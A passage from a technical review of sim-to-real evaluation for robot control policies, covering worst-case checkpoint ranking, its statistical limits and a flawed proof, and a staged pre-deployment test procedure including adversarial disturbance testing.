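Simulation is fairly good at choosing between policies that differ a lot. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), it picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons with a real robot, but its predicted success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points. Hickok found that simulated and real rankings matched exactly, but the top two controllers completed 29 and 24 of 45 real tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns against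 trusting a simulator just because it looks realistic and recommends checking it against paired measurements on the robot.

Checkpoints from one training run are harder to rank because they differ so little. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tried to do it for the G1 by estimating how badly each checkpoint might transfer. They first run a checkpoint in simulation and record how often each combination of reward terms occurs. Suppose a combination $s$ occurs in a fraction $q(s)$ of the time steps and earns a reward of $\psi(s)$. They then look for the least favourable frequencies $\rho(s)$ that are still fairly close to the simulated ones:

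$$\min_{\rho\ge 0}\ \sum_s\rho(s)\,\psi(s)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_s\rho(s)=1,\qquad \sum_s\frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)}-1\le k .$$

The number $k$ sets how far reality may depart from the simulator. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the true minimum. The designer computes this minimum for every checkpoint and prefers the checkpoint whose minimum is highest.

An invented example shows the effect. Checkpoint A earns 6 in half of its time steps and 14 in the rest, and checkpoint B earns 8 or 10 equally often. A has the higher average, 10 against 9. At $k=0.25$, the worst frequencies put three quarters of the weight on the lower reward, which gives

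$$A:\ 0.75\times6+0.25\times14=8,\qquad B:\ 0.75\times8+0.25\times10=8.5 .$$

The rule therefore picks B, the steadier of the two. Larger values of $k$ make the rule resemble CVaR. At $k=2.5$ all the weight may go to the worst 29% of time steps, and at $k=6$ to the worst 14%.

Khor and Weng tested 13 checkpoints while the physical G1 stepped in place, and five others while it walked over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs. The table gives the rank correlation with the real results, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For the walking test, the score measures only how upright and steady the torso stayed.

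| Basis for ranking | Stepping in place | Walking over obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Below 0 | – |
| Average reward in simulation | Below 0.25 | −0.3 |
| Reward against a trained attacker in simulation | Below 0.25 | – |
| Worst-case estimate, at the best $k$ | **0.55** | **0.9** |

Testing a checkpoint under deliberate attack can reveal a dangerous weakness, but the results predicted ordinary performance on the robot slightly less well than results from plain simulation did.

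The worst-case estimate looks promising, but it was tested on few checkpoints. With five checkpoints, random ordering gives a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and with 13 it gives 0.55 or more about 3% of the time. The true chance of a lucky result is higher, because these correlations are the best from several values of $k$, and the correlation varies irregularly with $k$. On the obstacle course, plain simulation also ranked the five checkpoints perfectly when the score included all the reward terms, so the new estimate could not improve on that ranking.

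Khor and Weng also claim to prove that the worst-case estimate ranks policies at least as reliably as the simulated average, whatever the simulator's errors. This can't be true in general, so the support for the method has to come from its experiments. If the simulator in the example above were perfect, A would be the better checkpoint on average, but the worst-case rule would still choose B. Part of the proof also wrongly assumes that shifting weight towards bad outcomes always reduces the variance. If a robot gets a reward of 10 in 90% of steps and 0 in the rest, raising the share of zeros to 30% increases the variance from 9 to 21.

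It is sensible to compute the estimate for several values of $k$ and shortlist the checkpoints that rank well for most of them. Policies trained on human demonstrations need another tool. Designers often choose among their checkpoints by the error on unseen demonstrations, but Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) point out in *RACE* that this error counts every deviation equally, whether or not the robot could recover from it. Their score also uses only recorded demonstrations, but it accounts for how earlier deviations carry the robot away from the recording. In their tests, its rankings matched success on real robots.

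### A test procedure before deployment

The evidence supports running the tests below in order from cheapest to most expensive, so that a bad policy fails before it can damage a robot. The designer first writes down the success rate the task requires, the failure rate it can tolerate, and the largest value of each disturbance measured on the robot. Setting these limits after seeing the results would make it too easy to choose ones the policy passes.

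1. Freeze the policy. This includes the network's weights, the control rate, any filters on sensors or commands, and the rules for adapting on the robot. Any later change means starting again from here. Run the task undisturbed in simulation, and record joint strain and other safety costs along with success. Stop if the policy misses the required success rate, or reaches it by breaking a safety limit, as the randomized drawer policy did.

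2. Sweep single shifts. Change one condition at a time at each of the six points where a disturbance can enter, for example at half the measured limit, at the limit, and at one and a half times and twice the limit. Stop if the policy misses a requirement at or below the measured limit. A sudden collapse just above it is also a reason to stop, unless the measurement is precise enough to rule such values out.

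3. Combine the shifts. Draw loads, friction, sensor errors and pushes together, leaving out combinations that the measurements exclude. A tolerated failure rate of 1% again calls for 299 runs without a failure. Stop if the failure rate exceeds the tolerated one, even if the policy passed every single shift.

4. Add delay. Measure the time from sensor reading to motor response on the real robot, with its computer under full load. Then repeat the combined test with delays up to the longest one measured, plus one control step. For a walking robot, count falls as well as return, because the G1 policies with the highest returns were among those that fell. Stop if the failure rate exceeds the limit at any delay the robot has shown.

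5. Train a fresh adversary against the frozen policy, as in the re-attack on ANYmal. Use several random starting points and more than one reward, including a reward for causing falls. Try the same attack on a policy with a known weakness first. If it can't bring that policy down, the search is too weak and the test doesn't count. Stop if an attack within the measured limits causes a failure that can be repeated. A designer might argue that the attack's timing would never occur by chance, but should have recordings from the robot to support that.

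6. Record the mildest failure. Lower the adversary's limit and train it again, because an attack learned at a high limit may be a poor one at a low limit. For ANYmal's original policy, whose threshold lay between 2° and 3° of false tilt, three more attacks, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, would locate it to within 0.125°. Stop if the mildest failure is no larger than the biggest disturbance measured, after allowing for measurement error. ANYmal's original policy had practically no margin over the tilt errors measured indoors.

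7. Run hardware trials, with a harness or a padded floor at first. Begin with undisturbed runs, then add measured loads and delays, and finish with hazards that no part of the training included, such as a wet floor or a dirty lens. Fix the number of runs in advance. With 95% confidence, 59 runs without a failure show a failure rate below 5%, and a plan that allows one failure needs 93 runs. Stop if there are more failures than the plan allows. Stop too if the robot fails in a way that the simulator can't reproduce, even once, because the simulator then lacks whatever caused the failure, and the results of the six earlier steps no longer cover it.
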